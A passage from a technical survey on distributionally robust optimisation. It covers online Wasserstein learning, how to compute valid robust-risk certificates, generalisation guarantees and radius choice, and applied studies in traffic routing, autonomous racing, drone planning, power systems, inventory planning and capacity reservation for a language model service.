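The experiments used only 15 and 10 training samples, so they give little evidence of how the speed-up changes as N grows. Most of the speed-up comes from avoiding repeated robust solves, which should also help with larger samples, but these results don't show by how much. The scheduling figures need extra caution because the adversary's search was approximate. It started from several points but could still miss the worst distribution, so the Wasserstein baseline may have been weaker than an exact one, and the scheduling study's upper bounds may be too low.

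### One step for each new observation

When data arrive continuously, a user could solve the whole robust problem again after every observation. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, adjust the existing decision instead. After each observation, their method does the following:

1. Add the observation to the empirical distribution, which recentres the Wasserstein ball.
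2. Find a nearly worst distribution in the new ball for the current decision.
3. Move the decision one subgradient step in the direction that lowers the expected loss under that distribution.
4. Update the running average of all the decisions so far, which is the method's output.

The main result compares this average with the best possible decision for a ball of the same radius around the true distribution. If the cost of moving a point is the ordinary distance, then after N observations the gap in robust risk is, with probability at least 1 − β, at most of order

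( log(N/β) / N )^min(1/m, 1/2)

when N is large enough and m is not 2. The proof splits the gap into the error from taking single steps, the sampling error in the data and the error of the inner solver. The first of these shrinks like 1/√N. The sampling error shrinks more slowly when m is above 2, and solving the problem fully after each observation wouldn't remove it. In high dimensions, the data therefore limit the guarantee most, at the same slow rate as for the radius of a Wasserstein ball.

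The theorem requires independent observations from one unchanging, light-tailed distribution. The loss must also be a maximum of functions that are convex in the decision and concave in the data. The radius can stay fixed as data accumulate, which is useful if the distribution may shift later, but the theorem doesn't cover a distribution that drifts during training.

If the observations are all different, each one takes more work than the last, because the method takes one step per observation and the inner solver in step 2 has to process all the data so far. The total work then grows like N², so ten thousand observations would need about 50 million single-point problems. Chen and colleagues mention a method by Wang and Stellato that clusters the data as they arrive, which could limit this growth for losses with affine pieces.

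The issue did not arise in their timing test, because demand took only five values. In this one-product inventory problem, the average gap fell from 0.026 after 10 observations to about 0.000006 after 10,000. Processing the whole stream took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.59 seconds for solving the robust problem from scratch at selected points.

A second test used daily bike rentals from 2012, with the 274 days from January to September for training and the remaining 92 for evaluation. The robust method's average profit on those 92 days was about 2% lower than that of ordinary online training (0.485 compared with 0.497), but its worst-case expected profit over a Wasserstein ball around the same days was 59% higher. The updates therefore provided the intended protection, but the change of season wasn't severe enough for the robust method to earn more than ordinary training.

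## Checking what remains of the guarantee

All of these shortcuts produce a decision, but many do not produce a reliable figure for its robust risk. Calculating that figure separately usually takes much less computation than exact training, because the decision is fixed. The calculation is the same whatever method produced the decision.

### Why an approximate decision can have a valid bound

Let P be the true distribution, R(x) the robust risk of a decision x, and C(x) the number the user reports. The statistical guarantee rests on two inequalities:

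E_P[ℓ(x, z)] ≤ R(x) ≤ C(x)

The first holds if the ambiguity set contains P, and the second holds if the computation never understates the adversary's maximum. Neither requires x to be optimal. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn state their finite-sample theorem for the optimal decision, but their proof uses optimality only to replace R(x) with the problem's optimal value.

Approximate optimisation therefore worsens performance, while approximate evaluation can make the bound false. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the loss is |x − z|, the data must lie between 0 and 12, and the radius is 0.5. Moving a point raises its loss by at most the distance moved, and the adversary can use the whole budget by moving the 10 to 12. The robust risk of any decision up to 10 is therefore its average loss plus 0.5. This gives a minimum of 3.0 at x = 2, and 3.5 at x = 4.

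If an approximate method returns decision 4, the worst-case expected loss is 3.5, which is 0.5 above the optimal value of 3.0. The 3.5 is still a valid bound for that decision. Reporting 3.0 alongside decision 4 would be a mistake, because the decision has an expected loss of 3.5 when the 10 moves to 12.

The first inequality holds for all decisions at once, so a user can try ten approximate methods, compute a certificate for each resulting decision, and keep the decision with the lowest certificate without reducing the confidence level. Finding out how much performance was lost to the approximation also requires a lower bound on the best possible robust risk, such as the one the shrinkage path heuristic provides.

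### Which way each approximation errs

Many training methods output a number that looks like a robust risk. The table compares that number with the true robust risk of the same decision on the same data.

| Source of the number | Error | How to get a valid bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average robust risk of small batches | Too low on average | Find the worst weights for all N losses |
| Log-sum-exp smoothing at the same λ and ρ | Too low | Solve the inner problems exactly |
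| Fixed λ with exact inner searches | Too high, or exact | Already valid |
| Fixed CVaR threshold η | Too high, or exact | Already valid |
| Separate adversaries, each with the full radius | Too high, or exact | Already valid |
| Gradient penalty | Either direction | Add Lr²/2 |
| Clustering at an unchanged radius | Either direction | Add the average distance to the cluster centres to the radius |
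| Heuristic inner search | Unknown | Prove an upper bound on every search |

Fixing λ raises the computed worst-case loss, while an incomplete inner search or smoothing at that λ lowers it, and the user can't tell which effect is larger. Overestimating one part of the calculation therefore gives no protection unless the user can prove that the overestimate outweighs the underestimates.

The error from smoothing is simple to correct when the adversary chooses from a finite list. If the list has M equally likely locations, the smoothed maximum is at most τ log M below the true maximum, so adding τ log M restores the bound. For M = 1,000, this adds 0.69 at τ = 0.1 and 0.07 at τ = 0.01. With continuous noise, the correction depends on the probability that the noise lands in the most harmful region. If that probability is 1 in 100, the correction is τ log 100, but the user rarely knows the probability.

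Sampling bias lowers the number further, and it affects even users who want the Sinkhorn set itself rather than the Wasserstein ball.

### Computing a certificate

For a reweighting set, the check takes one pass through the data. The user computes all N losses at the final x and then their worst-case weighted average, which for CVaR is the average of the largest losses. This works for neural networks as well as linear models because the worst weights depend only on the losses.

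A transport set takes more work:

1. Freeze the decision x, and fix the radius, the movement cost and the range of possible data.
2. Choose a value of λ.
3. For each data point, find the maximum over z of the loss minus λ times the movement cost, or a number proved to be at least that large.
4. Average the N results and add λρ. The sum is a valid certificate.
5. Try other values of λ, and report the lowest certificate together with the choices from step 1.

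In the example with x = 2, each inner problem can be solved with three evaluations, because the loss minus the penalty is piecewise linear and its maximum is at 0, at 12 or at the data point. The table gives the results.

| λ | Inner results for 1, 2, 3 and 10 | Average | λρ | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5, 5, 5.5, 9 | 6.0 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 8 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

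All three are valid, so a user who runs out of time can stop after any of them. How far the points move shows which way to change λ. At λ = 0.5 the adversary sends every point to 12, an average distance of 8, far over the budget of 0.5, so λ should rise. At λ = 2 no point moves, so λ should fall.

A certificate can be valid but loose, and a concrete attack bounds the gap between it and the robust risk. Moving the 10 to 12 uses the full permitted budget and gives an expected loss of 3.0. No valid certificate for this decision can be lower, so the value at λ = 1 is exact. A heuristic search is adequate for finding such attacks, because any distribution inside the ball gives a lower bound on the robust risk, however it was found.

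Meng and colleagues suggest using global solvers for the N searches when the data have a moderate number of dimensions. They mention branch and bound, and climbing from many random starting points. Branch and bound divides the range of z into regions and keeps an upper limit on the value in each, so it gives a valid number in step 3 even if the user stops it early. Climbing from random starting points gives only the best value found so far.

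### Why neural networks defeat the procedure

With a neural network, step 3 is usually impossible to complete, because an ascent method may stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. The value it finds is a lower bound on the inner maximum, but the certificate needs an upper bound.

Minimising over λ makes the problem worse because it favours the values of λ at which the search fails most badly. Suppose the search in the example fails completely and returns each data point unmoved. At λ = 0.5 the reported number is 2.75, already below the true robust risk of 3.0. Lowering λ seems to improve the number further, until at λ = 0 it is 2.5, the ordinary average loss. A correct search would give 10 at λ = 0.

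There are ways to prove an upper bound, each with a price. The simplest uses the steepest slope G of the loss. If movement costs the ordinary distance and λ = G, no move can pay for itself, so the certificate is

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(x, zᵢ) + Gρ

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that this is exact for convex losses when the data can lie anywhere. It is still an upper bound without convexity, as long as the value of G is proved. For a network, the user can get such a value by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. The product is often much too large, because the directions that one layer stretches most are rarely the ones that the next layer stretches most. If the product overstates the slope by a factor of two at each of ten layers, G is 1,024 times too large.

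A smooth network offers a second way. If movement costs half the squared distance and λ is above the largest curvature L, so that the inner problem has a single peak, a climb that stops where the remaining gradient has length g is at most

g² / (2(λ − L))

below it. Adding this amount gives a valid inner result. With g = 0.01 and λ − L = 1, it is only 0.00005. The hard part is proving L. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the curvature approximately by computing second derivatives at each training point, but the proof needs the condition to hold everywhere the adversary might go.

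The third way is to replace the inner problem with an easier convex one whose maximum is provably at least as high. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2017 that such relaxations had seen some success but might be hard to scale to large networks. Without one of these proofs, the number reported for a network measures only how well it withstands one particular search, and a stronger search might find a higher loss within the same radius.

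### A smaller radius for the statistical guarantee

So far the first inequality has required a radius large enough for the ball to contain P, and in high dimensions this radius shrinks very slowly as data accumulate. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) proves the bound with a smaller radius for smooth losses and squared distances. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the result to general movement costs and to losses with kinks, including those of ReLU networks.

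Both proofs work with the dual. Write φᵢ for the inner result at data point i and φ(z) for the same quantity at a random point z from P. The sample average of the φᵢ differs from the expected value of φ(z) because of sampling error. Le and Malick show that, with high probability, it falls short by at most λα/√N, for every decision and every λ above a small positive floor, where α is a constant. Therefore

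λρ + (1/N) Σᵢ φᵢ ≥ λ(ρ − α/√N) + E_P[φ(z)]

The right-hand side is the dual for a ball centred on P itself, with a slightly smaller radius. Its value is at least the robust risk over that ball, which is at least the expected loss under P. Sampling error effectively uses up α/√N of the radius. Azizian and colleagues point out that the remaining radius protects against a distribution shift between training and use.

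The two papers measure the radius differently. When movement is measured by half the squared distance, the smallest radius corresponds to a typical movement of order 1/√N in the first paper and N^(−1/4) in the second. For N = 10,000 data points, ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.1. The second paper's theorem is more general but weaker in this case, though it also gives 1/√N when movement is measured by ordinary distance.

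The constants are a bigger obstacle. In Le and Malick's formula, α depends on the largest loss, the complexity of the set of possible models and the floor on λ. If all of these and the critical radius described below were 1, α would be about 293 at 95% confidence, and the theorem would require around 2.6 million data points and a radius of at least 0.18. For parametric models, the complexity grows like the square root of the number of parameters, so a large network would require far more data points. The floor on λ is generally unknown, although the paper gives estimates for linear and logistic regression. These results explain why a radius much smaller than the containment radius can work, but users can rarely get a practical radius from them.

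Useful radii also have an upper limit. Each decision has a critical radius, at which the adversary can move all the data to where that decision's loss is highest. In the example, moving all four points to 12 requires an average movement of 8, so for x = 2 the robust risk stops rising at ρ = 8, where it equals the largest possible loss, 10. For x = 6, the loss is highest at both 0 and 12, so an average movement of 2 is enough. Beyond the critical radius, the bound is still true, but the user could have found it by looking up the largest possible loss.

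The theorem for ReLU networks bounds the true expected loss by the exact robust risk, but the inner problems that define this risk are NP-hard for these networks. To use the guarantee, the user still needs a provable way to evaluate the robust risk.

Reweighting sets need a different argument because their distributions put all their weight on the sample. Kuhn and colleagues describe results based on empirical likelihood, which builds confidence intervals by reweighting the data. These results use a radius proportional to 1/N, and the confidence level becomes exact as N grows. For example, a standard 95% confidence interval for an average loss extends 1.96/√N standard deviations in each direction. The robust risk over a chi-square ball of radius ρ adds √(2ρ) standard deviations to the average loss, so it matches the upper end of that interval when ρ = 1.92/N.

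With 10,000 data points, ρ is about 0.0002. At this radius, the adversary can raise the share of a group that makes up 5% of the data to about 5.4%. Raising it to 50% takes a radius of about 2.1, roughly 11,000 times larger. A radius chosen to cover sampling error therefore gives almost no protection against a large change in the population.

### What the smoothed problem guarantees

Villuendas and colleagues write that smoothing preserves the statistical guarantees of the Wasserstein problem, and cite work by the researchers who wrote both theory papers. The theorems give a weaker guarantee than that, because the 1/√N rate still holds but the quantity on the other side of the inequality changes.

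Azizian and colleagues prove that the smoothed robust risk bounds the expected loss on the true data with random noise added. Le and Malick call the guarantee for smoothed problems inexact, because the smoothed risk bounds a proxy for the true expected loss. This happens because the entropy term makes even the distance from P to itself positive, so a ball defined by this distance may exclude its own centre.

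If the loss is convex in the data and the noise averages to zero, adding noise can't lower the expected loss, so a bound for the noisy data also holds for the real data. If the loss isn't convex but its slope never exceeds G, noise with standard deviation σ in each of m coordinates changes the expected loss by at most Gσ√m. Adding Gσ√m to the bound for the noisy data therefore gives a bound for the real data. With σ = 0.01 and m = 10,000, the added amount is G, which could easily exceed the robust risk.

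Weaker smoothing brings the smoothed problem closer to the original one but worsens the theorem's constants. Le and Malick's estimate of the lower bound on λ shrinks exponentially with the ratio of the largest loss to the smoothing strength, and the required radius grows as this bound falls. For losses up to 1 and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the exponential factor is about 0.00005. Someone who used smoothing only to speed up training can avoid this problem by fixing the decision and computing an ordinary Wasserstein certificate for it.

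### What tuning the radius gives up

These theorems hold only if the radius is fixed in advance, or at least exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. Cross-validation ensures neither, because it selects a radius for good decisions on similar data, whether or not that radius is large enough for the bound to hold.

The absolute loss |x − z| with unrestricted data is an extreme case. Every radius leads to the same decision, so they all tie in cross-validation. With the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the user could report a risk of 2.5, 3 or 12.5, depending on the radius. Cross-validation may also choose a radius of zero. The reported risk is then the average training loss, which tends to be too low because of the optimiser's curse.

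The worst-case guarantee covers every distribution in the ball, however the user chose the radius. But tuning the radius removes the reason to believe that the ball is large enough to contain the true distribution.

One remedy is to fix a minimum radius ρ₀ in advance and let cross-validation choose only among larger values. The robust risk never falls as the radius grows, so if the bound holds at ρ₀, it holds at every larger radius, and the user keeps the full guarantee. Usually, though, nobody knows a ρ₀ that is both reliable and small enough to be useful.

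A more practical remedy is to use two radii. The user trains at the radius selected by cross-validation, freezes the decision, and then computes the decision's certificate at a radius chosen on other grounds. If a planner trains at ρ = 0.1 but has reason to think demand could shift by 0.5 on average, the certificate should use 0.5. The certificate is valid because it does not depend on how the user found the decision.

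Resampling can also estimate how reliable the reported risk is. The user repeatedly splits the data, trains on one part, and records how often the robust risk exceeds the average loss on the other. The user can then choose the smallest radius for which this happens in, say, 90% of the splits. Unlike ordinary cross-validation, this method chooses the radius by how often the bound holds. The 90% is an estimate, not a formal guarantee, because the splits share data.

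### What a held-out test can show

When sampling error is the only concern, a held-out test is often a better check than any of these theorems. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and B, and the user sets aside n independent points from P before training. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the expected loss of the final decision is at most

test average + B√( log(1/β) / (2n) )

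with probability at least 1 − β. For n = 10,000 and β = 5%, the extra term is 0.012B. It doesn't depend on the dimension of the data or the size of the model, and the test requires no adversary. If the user compares 100 decisions on the same test set, replacing β with β/100 keeps the bound valid and raises the term to about 0.02B.

A held-out set can improve the robust certificate too. Sinha and colleagues prove a bound on the robust risk around P that holds for all models, radii and values of λ at once, but it includes an error term that grows with the size of the model. The main factor in that term is √(d/N). With d = 1,000,000 parameters and N = 60,000 data points, it is about 4, which is more than the range of a loss between 0 and 1. They concede that the term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out when comparing the certificate with test results. They suggest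 applying the dual to test examples instead.

If x and λ are fixed before the user looks at the test set, Hoeffding's inequality applies to this version as well. The worst expected loss over all distributions within ρ of P is then at most

λρ + (1/n) Σⱼ φⱼ + B√( log(1/β) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − β, where φⱼ is the inner result at test point j. Here B must bound the loss everywhere the adversary can move a point. This covers sampling error and shifts up to ρ together, with no term for the complexity of the model. The inner results still have to be true maxima or proved upper bounds, so it doesn't solve the problem with neural networks.

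The value of ρ has to come from somewhere else. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares Wasserstein methods with conformal prediction, which ranks held-out scores to find a threshold that a new score will fall below with a chosen probability. Without shift, conformal prediction needs no knowledge of the distribution, while the radius that certifies the Wasserstein threshold depends on properties of the unknown distribution. When the test distribution differs from the calibration distribution, both methods in the paper's formulation need a known limit on the difference as an input, and calibration data from the old conditions cannot provide it.

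Data from the new conditions help only with the conditions they represent. If a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 10,000 patients from a second hospital, the average loss bounds the expected loss at the second hospital but not at a third. A robust certificate covers every hospital within its radius, including those where nobody has collected data, but the user has to argue that the third hospital is within that radius.

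The user can make that argument by measuring the distance between samples from the two hospitals. This works well in one dimension, where the user can sort two samples of equal size and average the differences between matching values. In high dimensions, the measured distance is mostly sampling error, because even two samples from the same distribution look far apart. The containment radius is so large for the same reason.

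If the average loss on shifted test data exceeds the certificate by more than sampling error can explain, either the shifted distribution lies outside the ball or the certificate was never valid. To tell which, the user can first check the inner searches, starting with the data points where different starting locations lead to different maxima.

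## Evidence from operational decisions

Measuring how much robustness an approximation loses requires solving the same problem exactly and comparing the two decisions. Few operational studies do this, because people mostly approximate problems they can't solve exactly. The usual comparison is with ordinary training, which shows whether the approximate method was worth using but not how much robustness it lost. The main tests below were simulations, replays of recorded data or trials with small vehicles, rather than deployments.

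### Routing traffic and choosing networks

Villuendas and colleagues consider two decisions with complicated constraints. In traffic assignment, a planner divides travellers among the routes of a road network, where each road gets slower as more people use it. The planner is unsure how long each road takes when empty and how quickly congestion builds up. In the quadratic spanning tree problem, the planner picks links that connect every node of a network at the lowest total cost, which can include an extra cost for each pair of chosen links.

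An ordinary gradient step could break the constraints, and repairing the decision afterwards may be slow. The usual description of the allowed spanning trees has an inequality for every subset of nodes, which means about 10¹⁵ inequalities for 50 nodes. The Frank–Wolfe method avoids them:

1. Draw a small batch of data points, generate random variations of each, and estimate the gradient of the smoothed robust objective.
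2. Average this estimate with earlier ones to reduce the noise.
3. Treat the gradient as a list of fixed costs, and find the allowed decision with the lowest total cost. For traffic, this means sending everyone along the shortest path. For spanning trees, it means finding an ordinary cheapest tree.
4. Move the current decision part of the way towards that one.

Fast standard algorithms exist for both versions of step 3. The result of step 4 always satisfies the constraints, because it is a weighted average of allowed decisions. The multiplier λ changes along with the decision.

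Step 1 uses a batch to save memory. With 100 data points, a full gradient for the 350-link network described earlier would need about 122 million random numbers, while a batch of ten needs 12 million.

Villuendas and colleagues prove that the error in the smoothed objective shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^(1/3) after t updates. Over the 5,000 updates they allowed in their experiments, this bound falls only by a factor of about eight. Such proofs also normally require unbiased gradients, but sampling leaves some bias at any fixed number of samples. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

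The traffic experiment was a simulation on a standard model of Sioux Falls with 24 nodes and 76 links. The training scenarios had mild congestion, while the test scenarios had much worse congestion and slightly lower road capacities. On the test scenarios, the average loss, a measure of total travel time, was 1.04 million for the robust decision and 1.92 million for the decision from ordinary training. Ordinary training did better on the training scenarios.

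It is hard to tell how large a shift the robust decision was built to withstand. Villuendas and colleagues set the smoothing strength τ to 0.001, but the losses run to hundreds of thousands. Unless they rescaled the losses first, nearly all the weight falls on the worst of the 100 random samples around each data point. They also cap λ at a value estimated by sampling, and a cap that is too low lets the adversary exceed the stated radius.

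The spanning-tree experiments used randomly generated graphs and cost matrices. The test matrices had different base costs, different missing entries and more noise. The experiments covered ten graph densities, with ten instances each. The robust decisions had a lower average loss under shift at every density, but the advantage varied a lot between instances, especially on sparse graphs.

Sparse graphs have fewer spanning trees to choose from, so ordinary training has less opportunity to overfit. Villuendas and colleagues bound the excess loss of ordinary training when the number of possible decisions is finite. With 1,000 data points, losses between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.22 for ten possible decisions and 1.24 for all the spanning trees of a complete 50-node graph.

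These main tests compared the smoothed method only with ordinary training, so they don't measure how much robustness the smoothing lost. An appendix adds a comparison with an exact solution, which needs no smoothing. If the costs can take any value, including negative ones, the robust risk is the average cost plus √ρ‖x‖². On three instances, both robust methods beat ordinary training on unseen data. The exact solution did best on one instance, the smoothed solution did best on another, and the two were comparable on the third. The exact solution has the lowest robust risk by definition, so the smoothed one can do better on unseen data only because those data are not the worst case.

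The same formula shows a problem with applying these results to real networks. The method returns fractional decisions, such as half of one link and half of another, and Villuendas and colleagues leave the rounding to other methods. But every real tree on 50 nodes has exactly 49 links, so ‖x‖² is always 49 and robustness adds the same amount to each tree. When costs are unrestricted, robustness therefore doesn't change which real tree is best.

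### Racing with 100 milliseconds to plan

An autonomous racing car has to choose its path in a fraction of a second without knowing how its opponent will drive. *FormulaZero* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) builds a library of driving styles by making simulated cars race against copies of themselves. During a race, the car assigns a probability to each style and updates these probabilities as it observes its opponent. It scores each possible path by the worst expected cost over a chi-square ball around the probabilities, thus reweighting possible opponents instead of data points.

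Scoring a path exactly requires computing its cost against every opponent in the library. To finish within about 100 milliseconds on the car's computer, the planner draws eight opponents according to their current probabilities and computes the robust cost on those. As the probabilities concentrate on fewer opponents, the planner draws the same ones repeatedly and has fewer costs to compute.

The approximation has the same weakness as training on small batches, because the adversary can put weight only on opponents that the planner drew. With ten equally likely opponents, eight draws miss any particular one 43% of the time. Sinha and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order √(log n / n) for n draws, so four times as many draws roughly halve the bound. But the constants are large. For costs between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence, the bound at eight draws exceeds the whole range of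 costs, so it gives no useful guarantee there. Pushing it below 0.5 takes more than 10,000 draws.

The table shows the results of 400 simulated races at each radius, with the radii converted to the convention used earlier. At a radius of 4, the adversary can put all its weight on one of the eight opponents. Near-collisions are moments when the cars are less than half a second from hitting each other.

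| Radius | Near-collisions, fixed probabilities | Wins, fixed probabilities | Wins, updated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 7.9% | 59% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 6.5% | 59% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 4.8% | 54% | 59% |
| 1.6 | 5.4% | 50% | 57% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 51% | 59% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 50% | 59% |

Robustness made the car more cautious and reduced its wins, but learning about the opponent recovered most of the lost wins. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the car balances safety and performance. However, they measured near-collisions only with fixed probabilities, not with learning, which makes the car more aggressive. The table therefore doesn't show that one car achieved both the lower near-collision rate and the higher win rate.

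As a test under shift, the car raced two human-designed opponents from outside the library, again in simulation. At the largest radius, updating the probabilities raised the win rate from 48% to 72% against one and from 57% to 74% against the other. At the smallest radius, the gains were smaller and not statistically significant.

Another simulation compared sampling opponents with using all ten at every step. Using all ten produced fewer errors in identifying the opponent but took about 1.5 times as long, which was too slow for the real car. The comparison did not include collisions or wins, so sampling's effect on safety remains unknown. Physical races between two one-tenth-scale cars showed that the learning also works outside simulation, although it needed about four times as many observations.

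### Turning the adversary into a safety margin

Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *DR2-MPPI*, avoid the adversary's search altogether. Their robot planner tries one or two thousand random control sequences at every step and checks each against ten predictions of where every obstacle will be. The loss is the required clearance minus the actual clearance. Since moving an obstacle by one metre can reduce the clearance by at most one metre, a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ gives

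worst-case CVaR ≤ CVaR on the predictions + ρ/α

Here α = 5%, so the second term is 20 times the radius. This term is the same for every path, so robust planning amounts to keeping a larger distance from obstacles. With only ten predictions, CVaR at 5% is the loss under the worst one.

The bound is often exact, because the adversary can use its whole budget to move the worst 5% of predicted positions straight towards the robot by ρ/α each, which raises CVaR by ρ/α. The bound can be too high only when the obstacle is so close that it would hit the robot before the adversary used up the budget. So although the study has no exact robust baseline, the approximation to the inner problem probably loses little when obstacles are far away.

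Beklaryan and colleagues simulated a ground vehicle in a roundabout and a small drone flying among two others. The mismatch came from predictions that the planner reused while the obstacles kept changing speed. The table gives collisions in 100 runs and average planning times.

| Planner | Vehicle collisions | Vehicle task cost | Vehicle planning time | Drone collisions | Drone planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
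| Existing CVaR planner | 52 | 6.66 | 18.8 ms | 47 | 11.4 ms |
| Existing planner with the same margin | 0 | 9.95 | 19.3 ms | 2 | 11.4 ms |
| New planner, zero radius | 67 | 6.81 | 18.7 ms | 37 | 11.6 ms |
| New planner, chosen radius | 0 | 7.29 | 19.2 ms | 1 | 11.7 ms |

The margin prevented nearly all the collisions and took almost no extra time. An existing planner with the same margin was about as safe but completed its tasks less efficiently. Beklaryan and colleagues chose the radius by trying many values in each scenario, so the tests show that a suitable margin exists but not that a user could have calculated it in advance.

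They also flew two real drones along the same figure-eight path in opposite directions. The robust planner had no collisions in five runs, while the same planner with a zero radius collided in three. Five clean runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. The radius they chose for the real drones was nearly six times the one from the drone simulation, which suggests that the simulation understated the prediction errors.

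### Power systems

For some safety questions, the exact worst case is easy to compute. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) describes a robot motion planner that computes the largest probability of reaching a given region over a Wasserstein ball around M possible states. The planner sorts the states by their distance to the region and moves the nearest ones into it until the ball allows no further movement. This takes O(M log M) time.

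The same reasoning applies to a power grid. Suppose an operator has ten equally likely forecast errors, and the two nearest to the unsafe region lie at distances 1 and 3. Moving both into the region takes a movement of 0.4, averaged over all ten errors, so the probability of an unsafe outcome stays at or below 20% for every radius up to 0.4. These distances are hard to calculate in a full model of an alternating-current grid, so *Certified Safety Radii in Forecast-Error Space* (2026) replaces them with proved lower bounds. If the bounds were 0.8 and 2.5, the largest acceptable radius would fall to 0.33. The plan would still be safe, but the operator might reject a cheaper plan that was also safe.

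Some other power problems don't need an approximation. *Virtual power plants* are groups of small generators, batteries and flexible loads that one operator controls together. In *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026), the cost is affine in the uncertain electricity price, so the robust cost is exactly the average cost plus ρ times the plant's net exposure to the price.

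Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Dispatch of Multi-Energy Microgrid*, keep the Wasserstein set and look for a faster way to solve the problem. Their algorithm breaks it into smaller problems and uses the structure of the worst-case distribution. In numerical tests, it performed well against popular algorithms for two-stage robust problems. This comparison measures computation, whereas comparing their robust plan with plans from ordinary training and classical robust optimisation shows the effect of the ambiguity set. Like the earlier dispatch example, which took under five seconds, this result is a reason to try a specialised exact method before changing the objective.

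### Exact and approximate inventory plans

The clearest comparison comes from *Data-Driven Robust Inventory Planning and Advertising under Product Return* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studies how an online fashion retailer can decide, before a selling season, how much of each product to stock and which products to advertise. Advertising one product can change the sales and returns of the others. The data cover 76 weeks of real sales, returns and advertising clicks for ten products.

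The user sets a profit target T instead of a radius. The method then looks for the plan with the smallest number κ such that

expected profit ≥ T − κ × W(Q, P̂)

for every distribution Q. The result is a bound for every radius at once, and a smaller κ means that profit falls more slowly as conditions move away from the data.

An exact formulation has to include every combination of products that could end the season with unsold stock, so its size grows like 2^N·N·S for N products and S samples. The approximation replaces each product's unsold stock with an affine function that is never lower than the true amount, which reduces the growth to S·N². Ignoring constants, the approximate problem is about 100 times smaller for ten products and about 50,000 times smaller for 20.

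An example with one product shows why so little is lost. Suppose a seller stocks 5 units and one data point has a demand of 8, so nothing is left unsold. If demand falls by 3, still nothing is left, and if it falls by 8, all 5 units remain. The affine function can assign 5/8 of a unit of unsold stock to each unit by which demand falls. It then gives 1.9 units instead of none after a fall of 3, but it is correct for falls of 0 and 8. An adversary who wants the most unsold stock per unit of movement would reduce demand to zero, where the function is correct. Zhang and colleagues prove that the approximation gives the exact κ whenever there is only one product.

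With several products, the approximate κ may be too high, which weakens the certificate but keeps it valid for the same range of data. On instances that could also be solved exactly, the approximate solution's training profit was within 0.0003% of the exact one, and the approximation was up to 38 times faster. These results don't show how much κ increased.

The certificate and the exact solution share another weakness. Zhang and colleagues let the prediction errors range only between the smallest and largest errors in the training data. Their theorem about new data has no such limit, so the κ they compute may be too small for the theorem.

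In offline tests based on the retailer's records, the robust plans earned about 6% more on new data than plans from ordinary training (6.39% in the paper's abstract and 6.17% in its introduction). They earned more in 74.5% of instances. The gain was largest when training data were scarce, so these tests are mainly evidence that robust training protects against sampling error.

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a multi-item newsvendor problem, using the Nyström approximation, which reconstructs a large matrix from a small number of its columns. The full and approximate formulations gave very similar objective values and performed comparably on shifted data, and the approximate version always finished within five seconds. Meng and colleagues tested their own heuristic in a similar way, comparing upper and lower bounds with the exact solution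 of a 15-item newsvendor problem.

These comparisons are possible only on instances small enough for the exact solver. A tiny loss there is encouraging, but the approximation matters most on larger instances, where nobody can measure the loss directly.

### Reserving capacity for a language model service

*3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) trains a neural network to predict demand for a language model service so that its operator can reserve computing capacity in advance. Too little capacity lowers service quality, and too much wastes energy. The training is decision-focused, meaning it minimises the loss from the resulting decisions rather than the prediction error.

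The adversary is a diffusion model that turns random noise into realistic demand sequences in 500 steps. In each training round, the method first adjusts the last ten steps to produce demand that leads to bad decisions. A penalty on the diffusion model's misfit to the training data rises whenever the misfit exceeds a fixed budget. The method then trains the predictor on newly generated demand. Unlike a KL adversary, the diffusion model can produce demand patterns that never occurred in the data. But the search is non-convex and may miss the worst distribution, so it provides no certificate.

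Wen and colleagues replayed real demand records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, with simulated service quality and energy costs. They trained on conversations from 2023 and tested on seven data sets, including coding requests and demand from 2024. The table gives each method's regret, which is the percentage of the best achievable performance that it lost.

| Training method | 2023 conversations, no shift | Average of seven sets | Worst set |
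|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 36% | 68% |
| Ordinary, with randomly masked data added | 10% | 28% | 52% |
| KL set | 8% | 26% | 51% |
| Wasserstein set, heuristic search | 7% | 33% | 69% |
| 3D-Learning | 5% | 16% | 31% |

3D-Learning had the lowest regret on every test set. Even without any distribution shift, it did much better than ordinary training, so part of its advantage probably comes from better generalisation. Randomly masking some of the data did almost as well as training with the KL set and took about as long as ordinary training.

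3D-Learning took 4,900 seconds to train, compared with about 2,100 for ordinary training. It used 6.8 GB of GPU memory, while ordinary training used under 35 MB and the KL and Wasserstein methods used more than 400 MB. None of the methods adds computation after training, because they all use the same predictor.

No baseline was an exact robust solution. The Wasserstein method also relied on a heuristic search, so its poor results may be due to the search and not to the ambiguity set. The closest evidence on the loss from approximation comes from varying how much of the generator the adversary can adjust. Average regret was 19% when the adversary could adjust the last 5 steps, 16% with 10 steps and 15% with 15. A more thorough search therefore led to better decisions, and regret was still falling beyond the 10 steps used in the main experiment.

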